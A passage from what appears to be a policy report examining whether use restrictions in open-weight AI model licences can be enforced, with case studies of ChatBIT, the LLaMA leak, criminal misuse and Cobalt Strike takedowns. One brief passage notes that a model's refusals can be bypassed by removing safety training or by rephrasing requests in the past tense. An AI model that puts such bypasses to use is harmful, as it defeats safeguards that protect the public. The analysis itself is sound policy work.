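*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) widened the threat to such terms. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold the data, in breach of X's terms. Judge William Alsup, of a federal trial court in California, found that enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of the Copyright Act, a conflict known as *conflict preemption*. X had only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts but claimed an owner's right to exclude others. Its terms would also have barred fair use, which allows some copying without permission, and restricted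 material such as user names that Congress had left free for anyone to use.

Alsup distinguished X's terms, which applied to hundreds of millions of people, from a deal negotiated between two sophisticated parties. An open-weight licence looks much more like X's terms. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the *ProCD* court didn't decide whether conflict preemption applied, so even courts that follow *ProCD* could adopt his approach. Under Meta's Llama 2 licence, disputes go to courts in California.

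Terms that ban competition are the most vulnerable to preemption. A developer that forbids customers to train a rival model on its model's answers doesn't own those answers, but is trying to control who copies them and what others make from them, much as Genius did with lyrics. Such terms may also break antitrust law. Henderson and Lemley also call it hypocritical for companies to defend training on everyone else's data as fair use and then forbid others to train on theirs.

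A ban on fraud has a better chance because, to show a breach, the developer has to prove deception, which has nothing to do with copying. Henderson and Lemley imagine OpenAI suing the leaders of a disinformation campaign who had pasted ChatGPT's output into social media. OpenAI could say that it objected to the deception and the damage to its reputation, not to the copying. Judges may also be more willing to enforce terms that protect the public. Alsup himself said that copyright law shouldn't displace state privacy laws, because they serve a different purpose. Still, a judge who applied his reasoning strictly might decide that these terms also create a private copyright system.

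On this reasoning, the ban on fraud is the term most likely to survive preemption, but B, who broke it, never agreed to it. A did agree to the licence, but broke a different term, the duty to pass the licence terms on. That duty controls how people redistribute the model, which is close to the centre of copyright law, so it is much easier to challenge as preempted.

### Hacking and digital locks

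Two federal statutes may offer less help with these problems than they seem to. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. For years many courts let website owners use the Act against visitors who had broken the terms of service. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access don't exceed it merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. B may also be running the model on B's own computer rather than the developer's.

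Some scholars argue that removing a model's safety training could count as unauthorised access to the part of the model that the training had blocked. Henderson and Lemley doubt this, because the developer has already handed over the entire model.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. A claim under it again requires a copyrighted work, and downloading a public file doesn't involve breaking a lock. A model's trained refusals are also poor locks, since users have got around some of them by rephrasing a request in the past tense. The Copyright Office took the position in 2024 that bypassing such safeguards is not circumvention under the statute. Trade secret law would help even less, because the developer has already published the secret.

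### What a victory would be worth

Even if the developer overcomes the preemption defence and wins its contract claim against A, contract damages compensate for a loss, and a developer who gives a model away will struggle to show one. Clauses that require payment are easier to enforce because the unpaid fee is the loss, and even courts that preempt claims over other terms often let claims for breach of a promise to pay proceed. American contract law may therefore be more useful for enforcing the newer licences that charge large businesses than the older ones that forbid harm.

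The developer could also ask for an injunction ordering A to take down the upload or restore the terms. The court could punish A for contempt if A disobeyed, but the order wouldn't retrieve the copies that B and others already had. Mitchell warns that a suit might produce "little more than a promise to stop violating the license", with no money to pay the lawyers.

The developer has no contract claim against B. If copyright did cover the weights, the developer could sue B for infringement, seeking damages and an order to stop using the model. If B had asked A to remove the terms, the developer might also accuse B of interfering with its contract, but courts have often found that copyright law preempts such claims too. The victims can still sue B for fraud and the state can still prosecute, as they could if the model had come with no licence.

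The listed company that wants to sell medical advice would be a much better defendant. The licence binds the company if it clicked to accept. The term concerns use rather than copying, and an injunction could shut down the product. No one knows whether the developer's chance of winning is above or below 16 per cent until a court rules on a similar case.

### The missing test case

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court for damages or an injunction over these terms, though developers had suspended some accounts on their own services. Developers had had opportunities to sue. For example, the usual licences for Stable Diffusion contain terms that would prohibit making sexual images of people without their consent, and people have used the model to make such images. But the San Francisco City Attorney, acting for the public, was the one who sued the operators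 of websites that produced them.

Henderson and Lemley don't think cost explains this, because the companies are among the largest in the world and can afford lawyers. They suggest that a developer has something to lose either way, because a defeat would set a precedent against its own terms and a victory would strengthen the terms of the websites it takes training data from. Many of those websites now forbid that use.

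Later disputes have come close to testing a use restriction on released weights, but have not done so. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and, according to Fortune (2026), responded by calling for "rapid, coordinated action" from industry and governments. Claude is a closed model, and a suit would have tested a restriction on training rival models on its output, the kind of term that Henderson and Lemley consider weakest.

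*Fastcase v. Alexi* reached court. According to the law firm Proskauer (2025), Fastcase had licensed legal data to Alexi for "internal research purposes", and the parties disagreed about whether that covered training an AI model. A ruling could show how judges interpret limits on use when AI is involved. But the case concerns data rather than a model, and the two businesses dealt with each other directly, so it can't settle what a developer may demand from a stranger who downloaded a model.

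### Narrow terms, and the case for statutes

Henderson and Lemley accept that a developer could still enforce a highly specific term, far removed from copying, against a user who actually agreed to it, especially in the Seventh Circuit. Unlike a vague ban on harm, a ban on using a model to impersonate real people is a good candidate, because it protects privacy and reputation.

Better drafting would also help. Mitchell describes a stronger licence than BigScience's that would require later users to agree to the restrictions, oblige anyone who shares the model to enforce them, and let victims sue. Such a licence would improve the developer's position if A passed the terms on, but it would not help against a B who never saw them.

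In the United States, a company can also use a contract to forbid some hate speech and disinformation that the First Amendment prevents legislators from banning. Henderson and Lemley therefore see some value in enforcing narrow restrictions on harmful use.

Henderson and Lemley still conclude that statutes should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Legislators answer to the public for the rules they make. A company writes its terms alone, chooses which to enforce, and is likely to put protecting its market first. Many of the uses that licences forbid are already illegal, and legislatures can prohibit others. They also warn policymakers not to rely on untested terms, as California does in its AI Transparency Act.

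Their preference for statutes supports only part of the critics' step 5. They want laws about what AI can do and how people use it, but say proposals to restrict or ban open models seem contrary to the public interest.

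## What hostile users have done with restricted models

People have broken use restrictions on released weights, though developers may not have sued anyone for it. The known breaches give some idea of whether hostile users fear a licence (premise 2), whether it changes what they do (premise 3), and who causes the worst harm (premise 4).

### ChatBIT

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a military chatbot called ChatBIT. It appeared in June 2024 in a journal of China's National University of Defense Technology. Of the six Chinese researchers, three worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They wanted help with open-source intelligence, which analysts compile from public material such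 as news reports, but ordinary language models invented too many facts to be trusted with it. The researchers therefore collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune a Llama model with 13 billion weights.

ChatBIT was almost certainly built on the first LLaMA, though many accounts seem to name Llama 2 instead. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, the Reuters story that made ChatBIT famous, Pomfret and Pang (2024) wrote that the researchers had used Llama 2, released in February 2023. But Meta released the first LLaMA that February and Llama 2 in July. Cheung (2024) makes the same mistake in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Zhang and colleagues' own abstract gives the base model as "LLaMA-13B", as does the security analyst Haver (2025) in *Artificial Eyes*.

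The Llama 2 policy, which most reports quoted, therefore did not apply. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* for the first model was stricter. It allowed only non-commercial research, and only by whoever accepted it. It banned use for military purposes and for surveillance, including research on surveillance. The researchers could have argued that an academic paper is non-commercial research, but the ban on military purposes had no exception for research.

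It isn't clear whether they ever accepted the licence, because they may have applied to Meta for the weights or downloaded a leaked copy. If they downloaded a leaked copy, they would be in much the same position as B, and Meta would probably need a copyright in the weights to sue them.

Meta responded mostly with statements. Its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A fuller version of the story, Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), also quotes a Meta spokesperson, who called the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant when China was investing so much in AI. Nover writes in *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* that Meta took unspecified action against ChatBIT's developers. That is probably a misreading,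 because Reuters reported only that Meta took measures to prevent misuse in general. Later that month, a journalist for Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* asked Meta how it enforced its terms and got no reply. The journalist found no public case of enforcement.

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had made from the same LLaMA model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, on scales that normally run to 100. The margins were small, and a chatbot just trained on military questions should beat one that wasn't.

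Cheung was more impressed, reporting that ChatBIT correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory while Vicuna got it wrong. A search engine could have supplied the same information, though. By contrast, Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records used to fine-tune ChatBIT "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of word fragments that go into most models. This comparison isn't fair either, because fine-tuning needs far less data than the original training. Reuters could not confirm ChatBIT's capabilities, and the paper doesn't state whether anyone had put it into service. The researchers hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions.

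ChatBIT is therefore weak evidence that ignoring a licence gave China a military advantage, but good evidence for premise 2. The researchers published under their own names, stated their military affiliations and identified Meta's model. If they had feared consequences, they would have left out at least one of these details.

Meta could hardly have noticed the breach while it was happening. It could have read the paper after June 2024, but the public reaction came only when Reuters published its story on 1 November.

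Within days of that story, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. According to AIhub's *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (2024), the exception reportedly also covered similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta's Nick Clegg argued that this would help make American open models the world standard (Fortune, 2024). Meta evidently thought these users needed its permission, so if the ban on military use had held anyone back before then, it was probably the United States and its allies.

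### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to control who got the first LLaMA. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, from 24 February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations who asked for access and agreed to the non-commercial licence, and it approved applicants case by case. A week later someone posted a link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to a torrent from which anyone could download all four sizes of the model. Torrent users copy pieces of a file from each other, so there is no central site to shut down.

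Whoever posted LLaMA on 4chan had presumably accepted the licence or got the files from someone who had. The licence let researchers distribute the model only for their own non-commercial research, so posting it there was a breach. Meta knew about the breach almost at once. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the way Meta had released the model. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst position. He told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

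Users soon put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated 20 March, named one GitHub repository and claimed that most of the copies other users had made of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta got this result quickly, without having to prove to a judge that it owned any copyright.

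The notice did not remove the torrents or the copies already on people's computers. It affected users who had posted openly on a large American website, who are not the people the critics worry about. Fifteen months later, Zhang and colleagues published their adaptation of the same model.

The leak also had political consequences for Meta, but not for the leaker. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" (US Senate, 2023). They predicted that the model would always be available to people willing to commit fraud and other crimes. The next month Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with a longer list of forbidden uses but no serious attempt to screen users.

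### Military work with and without restrictions

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung collected Chinese research papers that used Llama, and Haver went through patent applications, procurement records and contractors' advertisements. Only some of the models they describe came with a ban on military use.

| Who | Model | Purpose | How far it got | Did the licence forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
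| Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a defence conglomerate | Llama 2 | Jamming enemy radar in air combat | Computer simulation | Yes |
| An institute of the state arms maker NORINCO | Llama 2 | Simulated forces for military training | Research paper | Yes |
| National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2 | Processing satellite images | Patent application | Yes |
| Academy of Military Science | Llama, BLOOM and several Chinese models | Chinese news briefs from English-language websites | Patent application | Llama's did; BLOOM's has no clause on military use |
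| A Chinese defence contractor | DeepSeek | Open-source intelligence | The contractor says it supplied the PLA | Not if the model was R1, which is under the MIT licence |

The AVIC researchers reported the most impressive result. In their simulation, adding Llama 2 raised the score for jamming by roughly 25 to 31 per cent. The researchers designed the simulated fight themselves, so the score doesn't show how the system would perform against a real radar.

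Haver cautions that papers and patents show what people in the Chinese military and arms industry are exploring, which may not be official policy, and that companies selling intelligence tools have a reason to exaggerate. A patent application may also name a model that the applicant never ran. Still, the Academy of Military Science listed Llama and BLOOM side by side, although only one had a licence banning military use, which suggests that licences didn't matter much to its choice of models.

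Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models soon after they became popular in early 2025. DeepSeek dropped its use restrictions at about that time, but other factors explain the adoption better than a wish to use a model legally. DeepSeek is Chinese, its models were newer and stronger, and Chinese researchers had complained, as Cheung reports, that Llama had been trained on too little Chinese text.

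Domestic policing is harder to classify. Cheung describes research on using Llama to help police in the city of Yueqing sort crime records, surveillance transcripts and social media posts. If the model was the first LLaMA, the licence's ban on surveillance probably covered this use. But a police force acting on its government's orders has no more reason than the PLA to fear a Californian court.

Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers". RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore university, found that a year after the ChatBIT paper, concern in Asia had led to no significant change in policy.

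### Images of child abuse

The clearest harm to identifiable people comes from image models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, began monitoring AI-generated material in 2023. That year its analysts found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on one dark web forum, according to The Decoder's *Experts report alarming rise in AI-generated child pornography content*. They examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal. *Global collaboration needed as thousands of AI-generated child sexual abuse images emerge* (Munoz Aroca, 2023) reports that, of these, 2,978 broke British law and 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs.

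The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before, and 65 per cent of the videos fell into the most severe legal category. On one forum in December 2025, the analysts found 202 custom models for making such material, some of which reproduced the likeness of known victims. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025.

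These figures count what analysts found, and nobody knows how much more exists. The Internet Watch Foundation's *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the total rose by only 14 per cent in 2025. Since the number of videos rose by more than 3,400, analysts must have found far fewer still images than in 2024. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have looked in different places.

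The totals also don't show which models people used. *Pedophiles on dark web turning to AI program* reports that in 2023 the charity's chief technology officer, Dan Sexton, said he believed the images seen up to then came from downloaded open-source software. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSO exposes that paedophiles use open source AI* cites a BBC report that named Stable Diffusion. Some of the 8,029 items from 2025 may have come from permissively licensed models and others from closed services, so they can't all be counted as breaches of a use restriction.

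Offenders who used Stable Diffusion under its original terms broke its licence, which bans illegal uses, as BLOOM's does. But that ban only duplicates criminal law, and someone who already risks prison and public disgrace won't worry about being sued for breach of contract.

A developer would also have trouble finding these users. The custom models run offline on ordinary computers, and people who trade them on a dark web forum are unlikely to include the licence. The developer may learn from the news that people are misusing its model, but not who they are. The responses in the charity's report come from analysts and governments, and include a proposed British offence of possessing models built for this purpose.

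This case partly supports premise 4. The offenders break the law and do grave harm, but they need not be sophisticated threat actors, because the tools now require little or no technical skill. The best-documented harm from open models is the work of individuals with home computers, not the gangs and hostile states that make up most of the critics' examples.

### Hacking tools

The reports of criminal hacking are less certain. Transformer collected three involving Llama models in 2024:

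- Researchers at Indiana University found many hacking tools for sale on the dark web that ran on Llama 2 with its safeguards removed. They thought it likely that criminals had used the model to help write malicious code.
- The security firm CrowdStrike suspected that someone had used Llama 2 in a 2023 attack on a North American financial services company.
- A ransomware hacker told another security firm that he had used Llama to search through stolen data, but not for the attack itself.

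Meta's Llama 2 policy forbids malicious code and the furthering of crime, so the reported uses would all breach it if the reports are accurate. However, one report is based on suspicion and another on a criminal's account of his own actions. None of them shows how much the model helped, or whether the hacker could have done the same with another tool.

Meta's chances of finding out differed from case to case. Sellers have to advertise, so Meta could have found the dark web tools, though probably not the people behind them. The ransomware hacker's use is much like that of the intelligence service in the deterrence example, which wanted to sort stolen documents. It happens on a private machine after the break-in and leaves nothing for the victim or the developer to find. It became known only because the hacker talked. (Criminals misuse closed models as well, but there the company can close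 the account.)

If the hacker had used a model under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use, the hacking would not have breached the licence. Incident reports often describe a tool as running on an "open-source" model without naming the licence, so a list of such incidents can't show how often use restrictions fail. The incidents may only reflect a preference among criminals for free software they can run in private.

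### The users nobody sees

The count of breaches alone can't measure deterrence, because all these cases involve people who went ahead. Someone who read the licence and gave up left no paper, patent or victim. Suppose 200 organisations considered using Llama for military work, the licence deterred 150 of them, and 5 of the remaining 50 published their results. An outsider would see five breaches, and would see the same five if only those 50 had ever considered it and the licence had deterred none.

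The public record misses many breaches. ChatBIT is known because its makers wanted academic credit, but a secret project on the same base model would not appear in a journal, so the published work may well be the least sensitive. Criminals enter the record when an analyst, a security firm or the police come across them, so those who are careless or advertise are overrepresented. Breaches therefore look rarer than they are, and boasts by researchers and salespeople make the known ones look more effective than they are.

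A better test would compare use of a model before and after its licence terms change, as Llama's did in November 2024 when Meta made an exception for American defence work. If contractors that had avoided Llama began using it soon afterwards, the ban had probably been holding them back. But Meta was also promoting Llama to those customers at the time, so the test would have to separate the effects of permission and marketing. For child abuse imagery, investigators could compare how often offenders choose restricted and unrestricted models of similar quality, provided analysts recorded which model made each image.

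The missing evidence matters more for some actors than for others. An American defence contractor with a legal department could plausibly have turned down a model because of its licence. The PLA, whose researchers named Meta's model in print, is unlikely to have done so, as is a man who makes images that could send him to prison. Premise 3 could still be wrong about a few people in those groups, such as a nervous amateur who might stop because he took the licence as a sign that the developer was watching.

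## Enforcing terms through hosts, domain registries and other intermediaries

In March 2023, Meta got GitHub to take down 403 repositories without having to sue or identify the people who had posted them. Premise 1 of the critics' argument, that a use restriction works only by threatening the licensee, omits this possibility. A criminal who ignores every term in a licence may still need an *intermediary*, a lawful business such as a web host, domain registry or cloud provider, that does worry about courts. The fullest test of this approach against serious criminals involved Cobalt Strike, which is an ordinary program rather than an AI model.

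### The case against cracked copies

Cobalt Strike is a program that security staff use to simulate attacks on their own employer's network, so they can find the weak points before a real attacker does. They direct the test from a control server on the internet. Fortra, the security company that bought the program in 2020, vets its customers. Bob Erdman, Fortra's head of research for the product, said in *Disrupting Cracked Cobalt Strike*, a 2024 episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, that the company turns down about as many applicants as it accepts. Criminals therefore used *cracked* copies, usually older versions that someone had altered to run without a valid licence.

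Ransomware associated with these copies hit healthcare organisations more than 68 times in over 19 countries and delayed scans, test results and chemotherapy, according to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023). Microsoft's *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives* reports that one victim was Ireland's public health service, where hackers took over more than 80 per cent of the IT system in 2021. Groups acting for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies, so the users included the kind of sophisticated threat actor that critics of licences have in mind.

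In 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which health organisations share information about cyber threats, sued 16 people whose real names they didn't know. SecurityWeek describes the defendants as members of the Conti, LockBit and BlackCat ransomware gangs and the Evil Corp crime group, along with brokers who sell access to hacked networks. On 31 March, a federal court in New York authorised the plaintiffs to act against the servers and domains that the defendants relied on.

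### Why the hosts complied

Section 230, an American statute, shields hosting companies from most civil claims over what their customers do, but not from copyright claims. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a host can protect itself from damages by promptly removing infringing material once the owner notifies it. Richard Boscovich, the Microsoft lawyer behind the case, told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that he had added copyright claims because of this incentive, as some hosts were slow to respond to anything else. He recalled a jury awarding about a billion dollars against an internet provider, probably in the music industry's case against Cox Communications. An appeals court threw out that award in February 2024, so hosts may have had less to fear than he suggested.

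The plaintiffs relied on Fortra's copyrights in Cobalt Strike and Microsoft's copyrights in code that its investigators had found in the ransomware. Microsoft's claim was legally riskier because it depended on an appeals court's ruling in *Google v. Oracle* that copyright can protect the interfaces through which programs communicate. The Supreme Court later decided that case for Google on fair use, without deciding whether copyright protects such interfaces.

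A copyright owner can send takedown notices without going to court, and Fortra had been sending them to sites that shared cracked copies. But exchanging notices and replies takes time, and Boscovich said that a court order sped up the process enormously. The order also let the plaintiffs seize domains without warning their owners. To get this power, the plaintiffs had to show that the harm to the public outweighed the domain owners' right to be heard first, and the evidence about hospitals helped to show that more than a company's property was at stake. No American host contested a takedown.

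Microsoft automated most of the work. Its software searched the internet for control servers, contacted them and read the licence number embedded in each copy. Fortra, which issues the numbers, could tell which ones were forged or stolen. The system then sent hosting companies roughly 2,000 email notices a day. An American order has no force abroad, so Microsoft wrote more than 30 versions of the notice to suit the laws of different countries. Microsoft had started with its own cloud service, Azure, where it could remove cracked copies under its terms of service.

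When the plaintiffs seized a domain, Microsoft pointed it at its own server. Infected computers that tried to contact the criminals connected to that server instead, and Microsoft passed their addresses to internet providers so that the computers could be cleaned up. Police could ask for a delay if a takedown would spoil an investigation.

None of this required a gang member to read a licence or fear a lawsuit, which shows that the "only" in premise 1 is wrong about licences in general. It is weaker evidence about use restrictions, because Fortra had never given the gangs permission to copy Cobalt Strike. The copies would have infringed its rights even if the gangs had used them to test their own networks.

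### What fell by 80 per cent

In March 2025, Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains and reduced the average time a server stayed up after detection to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

The 80 per cent refers to copies that Fortra and its partners saw each day, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*. Fortra's announcement doesn't include the underlying counts. The closest figures come from Microsoft's investigator, Jason Lyons, who recalled on the podcast in August 2024 that the daily number of active control servers had dropped from about 1,000 to "a couple hundred". In the same conversation, Erdman put the reduction at more than 50 per cent.

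Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, had no part in the lawsuit. It counts differently, adding up the control servers it identifies over six months. The table gives its counts for Cobalt Strike, for two similar free tools (Sliver and Havoc), and for all malicious control servers.

| Period | Cobalt Strike | Sliver | Havoc | All control servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 | 15,226 |
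| January–June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 14,248 |
| July–December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 13,720 |
| January–June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 17,258 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 21,425 |
| January–June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 14,952 |

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) recorded a fall of 41 per cent, which fits Fortra's account, but the next two periods don't fit it. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) shows a rise of 12 per cent in the months just before Fortra announced its success, and the count rose by another 10 per cent in the first half of 2025.

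Both records could be right. In late 2024 Spamhaus was finding about 20 new Cobalt Strike servers a day. If each stayed up for 50 days, about 1,000 would be running at any moment. If hosts removed each one after 10 days, only about 200 would be running, 80 per cent fewer, even though criminals were setting up as many as before. These lifetimes are invented, but 10 days is consistent with the takedown times that Fortra reported. Removing servers sooner is still worth doing, even if criminals keep using the tool, because it can interrupt an attack before the ransomware goes off.

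Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike fell by 68 per cent in half a year, to 80 per cent below its level in late 2023. Spamhaus doesn't know whether takedowns or a change of tactics explains the drop.

The criminals faced other pressure besides the court order. In mid-2024, police from seven countries, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, ran Operation Morpheus with information from Fortra. They flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, which took down 593 of them. Fortra also changed Cobalt Strike to make new versions harder to crack. Nobody has separated the effects of these measures from those of the lawsuit.

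### Where the attackers went

Some of them switched tools. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2025) found that Sliver and Havoc had each more than doubled in six months. By 2026 Sliver had overtaken Cobalt Strike. Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) also reports more use of Sliver and of Brute Ratel, a commercial rival that criminals have cracked too. Substitution can't explain all of Cobalt Strike's decline, since it lost 2,341 servers in early 2026 while Sliver gained 1,104. But the total number of malicious control servers was only 2 per cent lower in early 2026 than in late 2023.

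Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports a less dramatic change. It found that Cobalt Strike's share of the servers running such tools fell from about two thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, partly because the firm had begun tracking more tools. It also found growth in different rivals, with RedGuard taking Sliver's place in the ranking. Recorded Future thinks Cobalt Strike persists because it is versatile and familiar, and because its source code leaked long ago.

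Erdman told ITPro that Fortra had expected attackers to change their methods, and that they had. He also expected some to move their servers to places where Fortra and the police would find it harder to reach them. He told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains the plaintiffs seized were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction". Lyons said that the more sophisticated groups usually write their own tools, so the campaign probably affected them least.

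The ransomware gang in the deterrence example would stay profitable until the police broke up 82 per cent of its operations. An 80 per cent fall in running servers stops a far smaller share of operations than that, because a gang that loses a server can rent another and finish the attack. Still, changing tools takes time, and according to Erdman, criminals had begun warning each other about leaving their servers exposed. The campaign made the gangs' work harder and probably spared some victims, even though the gangs stayed in business.

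### Storm-2139 and NSO

Microsoft used a similar strategy to protect a closed AI model. In December 2024 it sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. It accused the group of gaining unauthorised access to its hosted AI service and selling that access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. Microsoft sued under federal laws against computer fraud, copyright violations and racketeering, among others. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Microsoft said that members then began blaming one another, some of them in emails to its lawyers. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

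A developer of open weights couldn't bring most of this case, because it depended on unauthorised access to Microsoft's own computers.

WhatsApp's suit against NSO, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, is the better example of a company enforcing its terms in court. WhatsApp sued in California in 2019, alleging that NSO had used its service to target about 1,400 people's devices. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the foreign states it worked for, but an appeals court rejected that argument. In December 2024 the trial judge held NSO liable for violating federal and state computer crime laws and for breaching WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed.

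NSO's customers were intelligence and police agencies, and no American court was going to make them pay damages. NSO was easier to reach because it was an identifiable company with revenue, and its lawyers appeared in court. So a state that depends on a commercial supplier is a little more exposed to enforcement than the intelligence service in the deterrence example, which did its own work. But WhatsApp's case against NSO took five years to reach a finding of liability, and WhatsApp could bring it only because NSO had used WhatsApp's service.

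### What carries over to open weights

Of the tools in the table, Sliver resembles an open-weight model more closely than Cobalt Strike does. Its developer gives it away under an open-source licence that permits any use, so an attacker's copy is legal and a host need not worry about infringement. A host may still remove a Sliver server under its own rules, but nobody can use copyright against Sliver the way Fortra did against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike.

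The developer of a model under a responsible AI licence has allowed everyone to copy it on certain conditions, so it has to show that a particular user broke one, whereas Fortra only had to show that a licence number was forged or stolen. The developer also needs a copyright in the weights, and it is doubtful that one exists.

It could do that because cracked copies responded when Microsoft's software contacted them. An attacker needs a reachable control server to direct an intrusion, but a language model only has to be reachable by its user. If someone searches stolen data with Llama on a private machine, Meta has no host to notify.

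Fortra also keeps some control over the software after selling it. Martin (2026) reports in *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after 'AI-driven' security incident* that the company recently revoked every current licence key and released a new version that rejects the old ones. This inconveniences all its paying customers and may have little effect on copies that criminals have already cracked. A developer of open weights can't revoke access this way, because the weights work without a key.

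The approach is more likely to work where misuse involves a public service or rented computers. Someone who sells a fraud chatbot or a tool for making sexual images of real people needs customers, and usually a website, a domain and a way to take payments. Anyone running a model as large as Kimi K3 will probably have to rent computers or pay a hosting company to run the model for them. That hosting company is a licensee with an address and something to lose. A developer could require it to watch for forbidden uses and close offenders' accounts. The ransomware gang could avoid all this by running a smaller model on its own computers, but that model would be less capable.

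The intermediary also has to be willing to act. Some hosting companies make their money by ignoring complaints. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2026) lists five networks that it believes exist to serve criminals. Stark Industries, which Spamhaus puts in the same category, had the second-highest number of newly observed control servers in the first half of 2026. Recorded Future expects established hosts of this kind to keep operating despite sanctions. They are unlikely to act on a letter about an AI model's licence terms.

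Doubts about whether copyright covers model weights may matter less than they seem to when the intermediary is an ordinary American company. A host that receives a takedown notice has little reason to investigate the question, because it loses almost nothing by removing the file. The person who posted the file can object, and the host must then restore it within about two weeks unless the owner sues. But the objection must include a real name and address and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. A criminal won't want to provide those, but a researcher or a company with a lawyer might, and the developer would then have to defend its copyright in court or give up. Takedown notices work only on copies that somebody else hosts, but there they may be more effective against people in hiding than against people who are willing to argue, which is the reverse of what the critics predict.

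### Removing models from repositories

Hugging Face is the most important host for most people. It can remove a model because the owner sends a copyright notice, as Meta did over LLaMA, or because the model breaks the site's own rules, which it can enforce even if the model isn't protected by copyright. In June 2022 it blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive section of 4chan, even though the developer wanted people to have it. Copies stayed available elsewhere.

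Copies of a model removed from a host can return quickly. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released a language model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, saying it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights soon reposted them on Hugging Face, as the model's Apache licence allowed. When the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face that August, another account posted a replacement within days. Stable Diffusion's licence also allows reposting if the use restrictions stay attached, so a developer that wants such a copy taken down cannot cite a licence breach by the account that posted it, whatever people do with the model after downloading it.

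Users can also move banned models to another repository. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to reproduce real people's appearance. It acted under pressure from payment companies, even though they owned no copyright in the models. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

Repositories could slow re-uploading by automatically blocking files identical to ones they have removed. But people routinely fine-tune models or compress them to run on smaller computers, and either change produces a different file. To recognise it, the repository has to examine the model or rely on the uploader's description, which someone who expects a removal can leave blank.

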